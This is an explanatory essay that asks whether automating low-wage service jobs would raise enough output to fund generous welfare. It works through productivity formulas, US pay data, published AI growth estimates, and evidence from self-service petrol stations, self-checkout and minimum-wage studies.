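# Would automating low-wage services pay for welfare?

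## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Some people argue that machines will take over most low-wage service work, and that the resulting rise in productivity will make a country rich enough to afford generous welfare easily. Low-wage services are service jobs near the bottom of the pay scale, such as serving food, cleaning, retail checkout and personal care. Automation here means having a machine or software do a task that a paid worker did before. Welfare means the cash that governments pay to households and the tax-funded services they provide, such as health care and schooling.

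Spelled out, the argument has six premises:

1. Low-wage services absorb a large part of a country's labour.
2. Machines can do most of that work, and do it more cheaply than the people who do it now.
3. Handing the work to machines yields a large gain in national output.
4. The gain reaches households, through lower prices or higher incomes, or it reaches the treasury through taxes.
5. The extra revenue exceeds the new costs that automation brings, such as support for displaced workers (people whose jobs end because a machine has taken over their tasks).
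6. Governments spend what is left on welfare, and not on tax cuts, defence or paying down debt.

The conclusion needs all six premises to hold, so a person can find each one likely and still doubt the conclusion. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, and thought them independent, would give all six together about a 26 percent chance. That figure is too crude to rely on, because the premises can be partly true (machines might do half the work, governments might pass on a third of the revenue) and some of them probably depend on each other.

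### Productivity, income shares and kinds of welfare

Two different measures go by the name of productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Take a supermarket where ten cashiers each work eight hours a day and between them serve 4,000 customers, which makes 50 customers per hour of work. If the shop puts in self-checkout machines and keeps two attendants, the same 4,000 customers need only 16 hours of paid work, and labour productivity at the tills rises to 250 customers per hour. (The customers now do the scanning themselves, and the measure leaves out their time.)

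Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of labour and capital (machines, buildings and the like) combined. Say the cashiers cost $20 an hour, or $1,600 a day, and the two remaining attendants cost $320. If the machines cost another $1,280 a day to buy, power and repair, the shop still spends $1,600 to serve the same customers. TFP is unchanged, even though labour productivity has risen fivefold. If the machines cost only $480 a day, the total halves to $800 and TFP doubles. The cost saving is the share of a task's former cost that the shop saves after paying for the machine, which is 50 percent in this second case. Any money for welfare has to come out of that saving, so a rise in labour productivity alone is a poor guide to how much is available.

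Even a real cost saving does not raise national output by itself, because the supermarket still sells the same groceries. GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year, rises only if the eight former cashiers produce something elsewhere, or if cheaper tills lead shops to open longer and sell more. If the eight stay out of work, output stays about the same, but the income from it goes to different people.

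The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. If a country earns $100 and employers pay $60 of it to their staff, the labour share is 60 percent, and the other $40 goes to owners as profit, rent and interest.

Transfers are cash or near-cash payments from government to households, such as state pensions and food assistance. Public services are services that taxes pay for and people receive in kind, such as a place in a nursing home. The distinction matters because a robot that lifts patients could make the nursing home cheaper to run, but it wouldn't change what the treasury pays for a pension of $1,500 a month.

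### Three meanings of "fund welfare"

A politician who promises that robots will fund welfare could mean any of the following:

- (a) Today's benefits, fixed in real terms (with the same buying power as now), take a smaller share of GDP.
- (b) Benefits keep pace with average incomes, so that pensioners and the unemployed get richer along with everyone else.
- (c) A new and larger transfer becomes affordable, such as a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without a means test or a work requirement.

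An invented country shows how much these differ. It has 100 people and a GDP of 1,000 crowns, of which 600 are wages and 400 are profits. The government taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 5 percent, which raises 200 crowns. It spends all of this on benefits, so benefits equal 20 percent of GDP. Then automation doubles GDP while prices and tax rates stay the same. The last row adds a modest UBI of 2 crowns per person, a tenth of the new average income, to the old benefits.

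| Crowns | Before | After, if owners take the whole gain | After, if wages and profits both double |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Profits | 400 | 1,400 | 800 |
| Tax revenue | 200 | 250 | 400 |
| Cost of (a), fixed benefits | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Cost of (b), benefits that follow incomes | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Cost of (c), fixed benefits plus a UBI | not on offer | 400 | 400 |

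If the owners take the whole gain, fixed benefits fall to 10 percent of GDP and the government has 50 crowns to spare, so the claim is true in sense (a). It is false in senses (b) and (c), because the government would be 150 crowns short in each case, even though the country is twice as rich. If wages and profits both double, the government can afford benefits that follow incomes, or it can freeze the old benefits and pay the UBI. It cannot do both, because (b) and (c) would each use all 200 crowns of new revenue.

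The shortfall in the middle column comes from the tax system, since the economy produces enough. Raising the tax on profits from 5 to about 16 percent would close it, provided that the profits stayed in the country and the government was willing. Almost any growth satisfies sense (a) as long as revenue does not fall, even though a pensioner who used to live on half the average income ends up on a quarter of it. People who speak of "generous" welfare presumably want more than that.

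### Who has made the claim, and in what words

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set out a detailed version of this claim in his essay "Moore's Law for Everything". The title refers to the way computer chips doubled in power for the same price about every two years. Altman (2021) predicted that the price of many kinds of labour would fall "toward zero" once powerful AI began doing the work, that goods and services would become cheap as a result, and that power would shift from labour to capital. He wrote that most people would end up worse off without a change in policy, so he proposed a fund, financed by a yearly tax on large companies and private land, that would pay every American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade.

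That is a claim in sense (c), and it depends more on the new tax than on automation. Altman assumed that the value of American companies would double in ten years because it had at least doubled per decade, on average, over the past century. He treated faster growth from AI as a bonus. Automation would mainly add buying power, because $13,500 buys more when prices have dropped. He also warned that redistribution would not work on its own if housing, health care and higher education kept getting more expensive.

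Altman has since become less sure of the economics. In a seminar published by the research organisation GovAI as *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), he asked listeners to take his forecasts about technology seriously but said that his "economic and policy predictions are probably bad". In March 2026 he said that if anyone had an easy answer to the shifting balance between labour and capital, it would already be in use (Fortune, 2026). Two months later, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026), he told The Atlantic that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough and that he preferred to give citizens a stake in AI-driven wealth. This is a smaller change than it looks, because the fund he proposed in 2021 would already have paid out partly in company shares.

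Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, makes one claim about the American national debt and another about household incomes. On the debt, he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath in November 2025 that AI and robotics were "pretty much the only thing" that would solve the crisis (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). In February 2026 he repeated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the country would go bankrupt without them, and stood by a forecast of double-digit economic growth within years. This is close to sense (a), in which existing promises become affordable because the economy outgrows them. *Elon Musk says AI is the only way* (Pringle, 2026) reports that three economists at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have since found that growth from AI would probably not close the whole budget gap.

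Musk told Kamath that robots would raise output faster than the money supply, so prices would fall. But the debt is a fixed number of dollars. If output doubles while prices halve, GDP in dollars stays the same, and so does the ratio of debt to GDP. Kamath suggested that interest rates would drop to zero and shrink the problem, and Musk agreed that this was likely. Solving the debt problem would then depend on low interest rates at least as much as on abundant goods.

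Musk's claim about incomes uses sense (c) and is more ambitious than Altman's. In an April 2026 post, covered by Fox Business in *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses*, he called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" as the best answer to unemployment caused by AI. He said the checks would not cause inflation because output would grow far faster than the money supply. This argument makes most sense if the government creates new money to pay for the checks, since checks funded by taxes would not add to the money supply. Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who has written about basic income for many years, called the prediction possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking" in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (2026).

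Later versions of the claim are bolder but no more specific about money. Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*, reports that at the White House in September Musk promised an age of abundance in which everyone would get better medical care than he does, and a reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job". By December Musk had changed the phrase to "universal epic income", which he expected in five to ten years. Gioino (2026), in *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income*, notes that he again tied the forecast to the national debt and the cost of benefits for the old. When his host asked where the average person would get the money to buy anything, Musk replied that people could rent robots and live on what the robots earned.

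Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who invested in OpenAI, puts more weight on falling prices. He told Fortune (2026) that AI would be able to do 80 percent of all jobs from about 2030, and that the $15 trillion of American GDP that consists of labour would "mostly go away". He also said that by 2040 an income of $30,000, or perhaps $10,000, would buy more than $100,000 does today. Governments could then afford a basic income more easily, because people would need fewer dollars. But paying $10,000 a year to the 250 million adults in Altman's calculation would still cost $2.5 trillion a year, and the government would have to raise that money in an economy that had lost most wages and the taxes on them.

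Khosla is the most explicit of the three about what could go wrong after automation. In his essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* he suggests that growth of 5 percent a year instead of 2 could fill "transition funds" like Norway's oil fund, and he says his hopeful picture is possible only with something like a UBI. He does not predict that governments will provide it, which leaves the sixth premise open. He says the result depends on "the policy approach of our elected officials" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

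### The narrower claim about low-wage services

Altman, Musk and Khosla are talking about automating nearly all labour. Khosla's list of jobs ranges from doctors and engineers to salespeople and farm workers, and his closest example to low-wage services is the two-legged robots he imagines doing housekeeping. In 2021, Altman expected software to read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and to do assembly-line work only in the decade after that.

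An older report from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, is a closer match. *Automation and Technology Increase Living Standards* (Burke and Sherk, 2015) describes a machine that cooks 360 hamburgers an hour and could save a typical fast-food restaurant more than $100,000 a year in labour costs, and a Japanese hotel that planned to have robots carry luggage and clean rooms. Burke and Sherk argue that competition forces firms to pass such savings on to customers, who spend the money elsewhere and so create other jobs. Their argument covers the premises about output and households but doesn't address the treasury. They favour automation as a substitute for policy, or at least propose no new transfers to accompany it.

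If only low-wage services are automated, there is less to gain, because the jobs pay little. The work is also largely physical or personal, and at the GovAI seminar the tax economist William Gale doubted that productivity would rise as fast where people deal with people. His example was the haircut, which takes about as long as it did 300 years ago. But most better-paid employees would keep their jobs and go on paying tax, so a government would not have to replace the income tax while also paying for a new benefit, as it would under Khosla's forecast. Khosla's $15 trillion figure therefore does not support the claim about low-wage services, and the common objection that there would be no wages left to tax does not apply to it.

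## How much output automating low-wage services could add

Low-wage jobs pay little, which limits how much a country can save by automating them. Pay statistics and a 1978 result by the economist Charles Hulten are enough to roughly estimate that limit.

### Hulten's theorem

Hulten's theorem links a productivity improvement in one part of the economy to TFP in the whole of it. *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) gives it as a weighted sum:

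growth of TFP = Σᵢ (Mᵢ ÷ Y) × γᵢ

Here γᵢ is the productivity improvement in industry i, Mᵢ is everything that industry sells in a year, and Y is GDP. If an industry with sales worth 4 percent of GDP becomes 10 percent more productive, TFP rises by 0.4 percent. For a task that workers do, the weight is what employers pay for the task as a share of GDP, which gives a simpler version:

TFP gain ≈ (pay for the automated tasks ÷ GDP) × cost saving

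Suppose a country has a GDP of $1,000 billion and its hotels spend $20 billion a year on cleaners, until robots do the same cleaning for $12 billion. The task is 2 percent of GDP and the cost saving is 40 percent, so TFP rises by 0.8 percent, which adds $8 billion to GDP. The robots use up $12 billion worth of steel, electricity and technicians' time that could have gone into making something else, but the cleaners are free for other work. In a competitive labour market their wage is about what another employer would pay them, so they go on to produce about $20 billion of other things, $8 billion more than the robots use up.

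The $8 billion gain recurs every year, but it doesn't grow by itself. GDP ends up 0.8 percent higher than it would have been and stays that much higher. If the robots take ten years to spread, annual growth is about 0.08 percentage points higher during those years and then returns to its old rate.

Readers can easily mistake a ten-year total for an annual rate. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen warned that a much-discussed forecast of 0.71 percent was the total over ten years. He would have found 0.71 percentage points a year plausible, which would add up to more than 7 percent over the decade.

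### What low-wage services cost in the United States

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) lists the number of jobs and average pay in each occupation for May 2025. Multiplying the two gives the total pay for each occupation.

| Work | Jobs (millions) | Mean annual pay | Pay bill ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food preparation and serving | 13.7 | $37,150 | 508 |
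| Cleaning and grounds maintenance | 4.5 | $40,880 | 186 |
| Home health and personal care aides | 4.3 | $36,120 | 156 |
| Other personal care and service | 3.3 | $41,070 | 134 |
| Cashiers | 3.1 | $33,180 | 103 |
| Total | 28.9 | $37,600 | 1,086 |

These jobs make up 19 percent of jobs in the survey but only 10 percent of the pay. Their total pay equals about 3.5 percent of US GDP, which was about $31 trillion at the start of 2026, according to a chart in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The country's 11.1 million managers earn a total of $1.6 trillion, about 50 percent more than the 28.9 million workers in the table.

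The figures for the year before are similar. Food preparation and serving had 8.8 percent of all jobs, or about 13.6 million, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data tables for the overview of May 2024 occupational employment and wages*. At a mean annual wage of about $36,000, total pay was about $490 billion. Most of the increase since then comes from higher pay.

The total is still rough. The bureau calculates annual pay as if everyone worked 2,080 hours a year, but many waiters and cashiers work part-time. If the average were 30 hours a week, the total would fall to about $815 billion. The survey also leaves out benefits, the self-employed and people who work for private households, so including them would raise the total. Adding retail salespeople, shelf stockers and nursing assistants would bring the original total to $1.4 trillion, or 4.5 percent of GDP, and no reasonable correction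 would bring it to 10 percent.

For comparison, Social Security, the federal pension and disability programme, pays about $1.6 trillion a year. All social benefits from American governments come to more than $4.5 trillion, but that includes Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes for the old and the poor. The next table assumes that machines take over all 28.9 million jobs and that every displaced worker finds equally well-paid work.

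| Cost saving | Yearly gain | Share of GDP | Compared with Social Security | Compared with all social benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $217 billion | 0.7% | 14% | 5% |
| 50% | $543 billion | 1.8% | 34% | 12% |
| 90% | $977 billion | 3.2% | 61% | 22% |

The gain is extra output, and only part of it would reach the treasury. Even if the government took all of it, at a saving of 90 percent, it could raise social benefits by only about a fifth. Split among the 250 million adults in Altman's calculation, the full gain would be about $3,900 each a year, compared with the $13,500 he proposed in 2021.

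### Output per hour and total output

As with the supermarket cashiers, total output grows only if the displaced workers produce something elsewhere. If machines take over all these jobs and none of the workers finds another, employment falls by 19 percent. If hours fall in proportion, output per hour rises by about 23 percent, though the true figure would be lower because so many of these jobs are part-time. But total output would be unchanged, and the country would have somewhat less of it to distribute than before because part now has to go into building and running the machines.

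Real cases will fall somewhere in between, and a small change to the formula covers them:

net gain ≈ pay bill × (cost saving − share of old earnings that displaced workers fail to recover)

If the cost saving is 50 percent and displaced workers as a group permanently lose a third of their former earnings, because some retire early and others take worse jobs, the gain drops from $543 billion to about $180 billion. With a saving of 20 percent and the same loss of earnings, the country ends up about $145 billion a year worse off, even though every firm that bought a machine saved money. The formula assigns no value to the free time of people who stop working, so it understates the gain from automation if they are glad to stop, but it is about right for people who wanted the job.

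Economists who expect a net gain from automation usually assume, as Burke and Sherk did for fast food, that nearly everyone eventually finds other work. This has mostly been true of the workforce as a whole over decades, but it is little help in predicting what a particular 55-year-old cashier will earn.

### So-so automation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for machines that are good enough to replace workers but hardly any cheaper. Low-wage services are especially prone to it, because replacing a worker can save at most that worker's wage.

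American fast-food and counter workers earned $15.46 an hour on average in May 2025. If a machine could do an hour of their work for $14, the restaurant would save $1.46, or 9 percent, which a chain with thousands of restaurants would probably find worthwhile. The worker would lose $15.46 for each hour the machine took over, more than ten times what the restaurant saved, so the country as a whole would come out ahead only if displaced workers recovered at least 91 percent of their old earnings. A machine that could do a registered nurse's work at the same price would save almost $35 an hour, because nurses earn $48.76.

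Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, explain how this can lower wages in general. When a firm automates a task, all the pay for that task goes to the owners of machines, even if the firm saves little. Demand for machines also rises. If the economy can't produce new ones quickly, their owners can charge more for them, and workers compete for fewer tasks without cheap, plentiful equipment to help them.

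Their first-order formula for wages, with their baseline values, implies that the average wage falls whenever the saving is less than about a third, assuming firms replace workers outright and no new tasks appear. This result depends heavily on how fast the supply of machines can grow. If it can grow without limit at an unchanged return, the average wage doesn't fall.

A so-so machine may save more over time. If the $14 machine costs $7 a few years later, the saving rises to 55 percent, and the early losses begin to look like a necessary step toward that saving. Firms will still tend to switch as soon as a machine is slightly cheaper than a worker, so workers lose their jobs when the gain to everybody else is smallest. But if a restaurant can't fill its vacancies, a machine there displaces nobody, and even a small saving is a real gain.

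### Acemoglu's estimate and its critics

Most published estimates concern AI in general and cover mainly desk work. They are useful here for their method, and because they show how much competent economists' results can differ with the same formula.

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025) uses Hulten's theorem to estimate how much AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. It estimates that tasks AI could affect make up 20 percent of GDP, that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, that AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost on each, and that labour is 53.5 percent of the total cost. Multiplying these gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent. Acemoglu then lowered the figure to less than 0.55 percent, because the studies behind it looked at tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success, while much real work depends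 on context and has no such measure. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* presents Acemoglu's calculation alongside those of other economists.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that in June Acemoglu still expected about 0.55 percent, with firms automating about 5 percent of tasks and GDP rising by 1 to 1.5 percent. He accepts that automation can bring large gains, but only if machines do the work much more cheaply or much better than people. For huge gains, he said, "we really, really need something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can). He doubted that AGI was close. But his inputs come from studies of models far weaker than those of late 2026, so his estimates of the share of tasks automated and the saving per task are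 probably both too low by now.

In 2024, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu and got a gain ten times as large. None of their inputs is more than three times his, but the formula multiplies the inputs together. Korinek and colleagues, who published through Anthropic's research institute, work out three scenarios for 2030 without assigning probabilities to them.

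The table below has one addition. Its last column takes the rate of adoption and the cost saving from each row and applies them to low-wage services, at 3.5 percent of GDP. (Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms. The table converts them to ordinary percentages, so their rows do not multiply exactly.)

| Estimate | Share of tasks AI can affect | Share of those where firms use it | Cost saving | TFP gain from AI | Same adoption and saving in low-wage services |
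|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% in 10 years | 0.2% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% by 2030 | 0.2% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.1% by 2030 | 0.5% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% by 2030 | 1.2% |

The last column shows how much the gain depends on the size of the pay bill. With the most optimistic inputs in the table, automating low-wage services adds about 1 percent to TFP, compared with 13 percent for desk work. The large estimates for AI are therefore the wrong numbers to use in support of the claim about cleaners and cashiers. The column is not a forecast, since nobody has shown that robots will spread through kitchens and care homes as software spreads through offices, and Korinek and colleagues leave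 robotics out of their model.

The highest estimate, a gain of about 20 percent over ten years, comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which multiplies 19.9 percent of tasks by a productivity effect of 175.1 percent and a labour share of 57 percent. The 175 percent is a projected rise in how much consultants, data analysts and managers get done with better models. But a worker who gets 2.75 times as much done needs only 36 percent of the time for the same job, a saving of 64 percent. Using 175 percent means assuming that customers would buy 2.75 times as much consulting at the old price. With 64 percent, the formula gives about 7 percent, close to Aghion and Bunel's estimate.

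Official and academic budget models project gains near the low end of the estimates. Fortune (2026) cites the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which projects that AI will raise total factor productivity by a cumulative 1.5 percent by 2035, and the Congressional Budget Office, which expects AI to raise output by about 1 percent by 2036.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson calculated that American productivity rose by roughly 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade (Fortune, 2026). *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, changed its assessment in March 2026 and now reports signs of AI in the national figures. But much of Brynjolfsson's figure comes from weak hiring, since the economy kept growing while employers added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. The figure also covers the entire economy, so it can't show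 whether productivity changed in low-wage services.

More evidence about how fast AI is advancing would probably not settle the argument. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that expert forecasters disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

### How the gain could be much larger

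Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes, because it weights each task by its share of spending before the change, and a large fall in price alters that share. The error is small in an example from Korinek and colleagues, where the formula gives a TFP gain of 3.2 percent and the exact solution is 2.9 percent, but it is large when machines are almost free.

The amount of output added depends on how much more of a service people buy when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0, people buy the same number of restaurant meals whatever the price. At 1, they keep spending the same share of their income on meals, so they buy about twice as many when the price halves. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5. The next table applies their type of production function to services that start at 3.5 percent of GDP, again on the assumption that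 all the displaced workers find equally well-paid work.

| Cost saving | Hulten's formula | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 8.4% |
| 99% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 6.6% | 17.5% |
| 100% (free) | 3.5% | 3.6% | 7.4% | no limit |

The simple formula therefore gives a cautious estimate, and the gain could be several times as large if machines were almost free and customers wanted much more of the services. The first column is probably right for supermarket tills, since nobody wants to check out more often. Demand for care could grow far more. An old person who now gets two visits a day might want help at any hour if it cost almost nothing. Restaurant meals and cleaning are harder to judge, because they would partly replace unpaid work at home. GDP would then rise by more than living standards, since it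 counts a dinner sold by a restaurant but not the same dinner cooked at home. The time people save is still worth something to them, but a government can't tax it.

If the elasticity is below 1, meaning that people can't easily swap one kind of work for another, the tasks left to humans limit total output however productive the machines become. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a model with this feature, which covers robots as well as software. For example, a hotel with free cleaning still needs a building, a location and guests with the time to travel.

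Machines can also make a service better or available for longer. A shop without staff costs little to keep open all night, and a hotel with robot cleaners could do every room twice a day. A calculation based on the present pay bill leaves these gains out because it covers only the cost of providing today's services. Acemoglu thinks the surest way to a large gain is technology that offers things nobody could buy before. His example was podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news. The value of services that don't exist yet is hard to estimate, and this is probably the best reason to suspect that all the numbers above are too low.

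Investment could raise output further. In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, a TFP gain of 3.1 percent comes with an 8.3 percent rise in GDP, because firms buy many machines and the displaced workers go on producing elsewhere. They did not build their model for low-wage services, but its equations can be applied to them. If machines took over all of this work at half the current cost, and investors supplied as much capital as firms wanted at today's rate of return, GDP would eventually rise by about 8 percent, more than four times the figure from Hulten's formula.

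Producing this extra GDP, however, would require about 15 percent more capital. Of the 8 points, about 2.5 would go toward replacing worn-out machines and a little over 3 would go to investors, who could have spent their money on something else. Workers would get the remaining 2 or so points in higher wages, an amount close to the TFP gain in the table above. The treasury can tax both the investors' return and the wages, so the extra GDP could raise some revenue, but not all 8 points are a net gain.

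The gains would be largest if robots also did work outside low-wage services. A machine that can clean a bathroom, cook in a cramped kitchen and help an old man out of bed could surely learn to do much of what builders and warehouse workers do. In May 2025, American construction workers earned about $420 billion, and people who drive vehicles or move goods earned about $680 billion. Adding these two groups would double the total pay for the work being automated, to about 7 percent of GDP. Adding nursing and repair work would raise it further.

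Progress in software could increase the dollar savings from automating manual jobs. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, wages outside desk work are 34 percent higher by 2030 than they would be without AI, because the economy is richer and people still have to do the manual jobs. Cleaners and cooks would then cost about a third more to employ, so a robot that replaced them would save that much more in dollars. The pay for each job would hardly change as a share of GDP, because GDP would be 32 percent higher too.

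Anyone who relies on such robots to fund welfare has returned to the broader claim of Altman, Musk and Khosla. The gain in output could then be many times what automating low-wage services alone could add, but much of the wage income that governments now tax would also disappear.

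## What happened where service jobs were automated

The estimates above assume cost savings of 20 to 90 percent. Some services have used labour-saving machines for decades, long enough to check how much the machines saved. In the best-documented cases, customers took over much of the work.

### Petrol stations

The share of American petrol stations that let drivers fill their own tanks rose from about 8 percent in 1972 to about 80 percent by 1997. *Customer-Employee Substitution* (Basker, Foster and Klimek, 2017) used census records of individual stations from 1977 to 1992 to work out how much paid labour the change saved. The census counts all of a station's employees, including mechanics and shop staff, so the researchers estimated how employment rose with each extra gallon sold at self-service and full-service pumps.

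In one study's preferred estimate, a gas station selling 700,000 gallons a year needed four attendants with full service and three with self-service. Other versions of the calculation put the reduction in attendants between about a sixth and a half.

Basker and colleagues treat the fourth attendant's work as having passed to the drivers. Sales per attendant rise by a third, but the human work that goes into each gallon stays the same, so the usual productivity figures overstate the gain. This approach probably undercounts the saving, because drivers already spent those few minutes waiting in the car while the attendant worked. Self-service therefore takes up one person's time per fill-up instead of two. Unless drivers much prefer sitting to pumping, a good part of the attendant's time is saved. Owners also stopped paying attendants to wait between cars, though drivers lost the oil check that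 came with full service.

Converting one pump to self-service saved the station only about $1,680 a year in wages (in 1992 dollars), or 23 percent of what the pump's attendants had cost. But the station gave up between $5,740 and $10,740 a year by selling that pump's petrol at the lower self-service price, so most of the discount did not come from saved labour. Basker and colleagues think stations had been charging full-service customers far more than the service cost, because those customers cared less about price.

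Some Dutch petrol stations later removed the cashier as well. *The Impact of Process Innovation on Prices* (Soetevent and Bružikas, 2017) tracked petrol prices at 2,973 stations from 2005 to 2011 and compared stations that went unstaffed with similar ones that kept their staff. Prices at the unstaffed stations fell by 1.0 to 2.1 percent in the week of the change and stayed down, a saving of €0.75 to €1.55 on a 50-litre tank.

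Dutch drivers already pumped their own petrol, and paying at the pump is no more work than walking to a till, so automation gave them hardly any extra work. This makes the Dutch stations a better example of automation than the American ones. However, the study has no figures for staff or wages, and the lower price is only indirect evidence of lower costs. Some stations also closed a small shop when the cashier left, which saved money by removing a service.

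### Supermarket tills

Basker (2012), in *Raising the Barcode Scanner*, found that the first barcode scanners raised a grocery store's labour productivity by about 4.5 percent within a few years, without giving shoppers extra work. The gain was small compared with the cost of installing the scanners.

Shoppers do much more of the work with self-checkout. In the supermarket example at the start, the machines saved 64 hours of paid work a day across 4,000 customers, or 58 seconds per customer. Customers lose more time than the shop saves if scanning their own groceries takes a minute longer than queueing for a cashier did, but they may save time if the queues get shorter. Acemoglu told MIT News that self-checkout is "a labor-shifting device, rather than a productivity-increasing device". That seems right for a full trolley and less so for a sandwich. Shoppers do seem to make this kind of distinction.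 A University of Illinois study found that they like self-checkout for some goods but prefer a cashier for fresh produce, flowers and large bags of dog food.

Good counts of cashiers before and after automation are scarce. *From Human Cashiers to Machine*, by Kim, Kwon and colleagues, uses daily records from 20 shops of a Korean office-supplies chain, three of which installed self-service tills between January 2022 and February 2023. Compared with the other 17, these three had about 16 percent fewer transactions at their staffed tills but only 4 percent fewer cashiers. The average shop had 2.6 cashiers on a given day, so the saving was about a tenth of a cashier per shop. Kim and colleagues also describe staffing as stable, which is fair for so small a change. Three shops are too few to generalise from, but the result shows one way savings can be lost, since a shop that needs somebody at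 the till can't cut its staff by a tenth of a person.

Supermarkets with self-checkout also lose more stock. In a 2026 study of 39 large retailers, the University of Leicester found that 54 percent of transactions now go through self-checkout, and that store losses rose by an average of 22 percent in the first year after the machines arrived. According to The Grocer, losses were 33 percent higher in stores with self-checkout than in stores without. An earlier estimate by Adrian Beck, also of Leicester, put the extra loss at 0.01 percent of sales for every 1 percent of sales that goes through the machines, according to Fuels Market News. At that rate, a grocer with a quarter of its sales at self-checkout would lose an extra 0.25 percent of sales, on top of a normal loss of about 0.67 percent.

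Shoppers at self-checkouts fail to scan something in 1 to 4.8 percent of transactions, at an average cost of €2.50, or between 2.5 and 12 cents per transaction. An American cashier on $16 an hour who serves 50 customers an hour costs 32 cents per customer. With the euro worth a little more than the dollar, missed scans alone would use up between a tenth and two fifths of the wages saved, before the shop had paid for the machines or for anyone to watch them. The loss to the country as a whole is smaller, because someone still uses the unscanned goods. Shops can reduce these losses. On-screen prompts get customers to correct themselves in more than 80 percent of cases, and one retailer used exit gates to cut walkaways, where the customer pays for nothing, by 28 percent.

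Some of the cashier's work also stays with the staff in another form. Andrews interviewed store managers and union officials for *The End of the (Checkout) Line?* and found that self-checkout reduced scanning but added supervising. *Please Wait, Help is on the Way* (Eom and Schneider, 2024) used a survey of more than 14,000 workers at large American shops and restaurants. Among workers whose store had self-checkout, 29 percent said it was always short of staff, compared with 23 percent of the rest. Self-checkout may not have caused the shortage, since the survey recruited people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and stores that struggle to hire may be more likely to install the machines. But if the machines had completely taken over the cashiers' work, stores with self-checkout would probably be short of staff less often than the others. Eom and Schneider also note that Walmart,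 Target and other chains have cut back on self-checkout, citing customer satisfaction.

### What happens when the minimum wage rises

Nobody keeps comprehensive records of which machines employers of low-paid workers buy. Economists have therefore studied increases in the minimum wage, which make these workers more expensive relative to machines. If employers respond by automating, the number of routine jobs should fall the most, because programmers can write down the steps involved.

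In *People Versus Machines* (2017), Lordan and Neumark studied Americans with no more than a high-school education from 1980 to 2015. They scored each occupation by how much routine work it involves compared with manual and abstract work, and called the top third automatable. A 10 percent rise in the minimum wage reduced the automatable share of these people's jobs by about 1 percent, for example from 33 percent of jobs to 32.7. The reduction in manufacturing was larger, at 1.8 percent. The average effect is small, but low-skilled people in automatable jobs became more likely to end up out of work or in a worse job.

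In the Chicago Fed's *Does Automation Always Lead to a Decline in Low-Wage Jobs?* (2019), the economists Daniel Aaronson and Brian Phelan found clearer effects in particular service jobs. Between 1999 and 2009, a 10 percent rise in the minimum wage went with a 2.3 percent fall in the number of cashiers. The number of food preparation workers, who earn about the same and often work in the same places, did not visibly change. Low-wage employment as a whole did not measurably fall either, because jobs that consist of dealing with people grew as routine jobs shrank. Most workers who left a routine job found another at only slightly lower pay.

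Aaronson and Phelan offer three possible reasons for the growth in interpersonal jobs:

- A shop with self-scanners needs staff to help customers use them. These jobs may vanish once customers have learned how.
- A café that replaces its till with an ordering kiosk has room behind the counter for another barista. Queues get shorter, so fewer people give up on their coffee, and the extra barista has enough to do.
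- Higher wages drive some labour-intensive firms out of business, and more mechanised rivals expand and hire.

The barista raises output by making coffee that nobody made before, but the scanner helper adds nothing to what the shop sells, and his wage reduces the cost saving.

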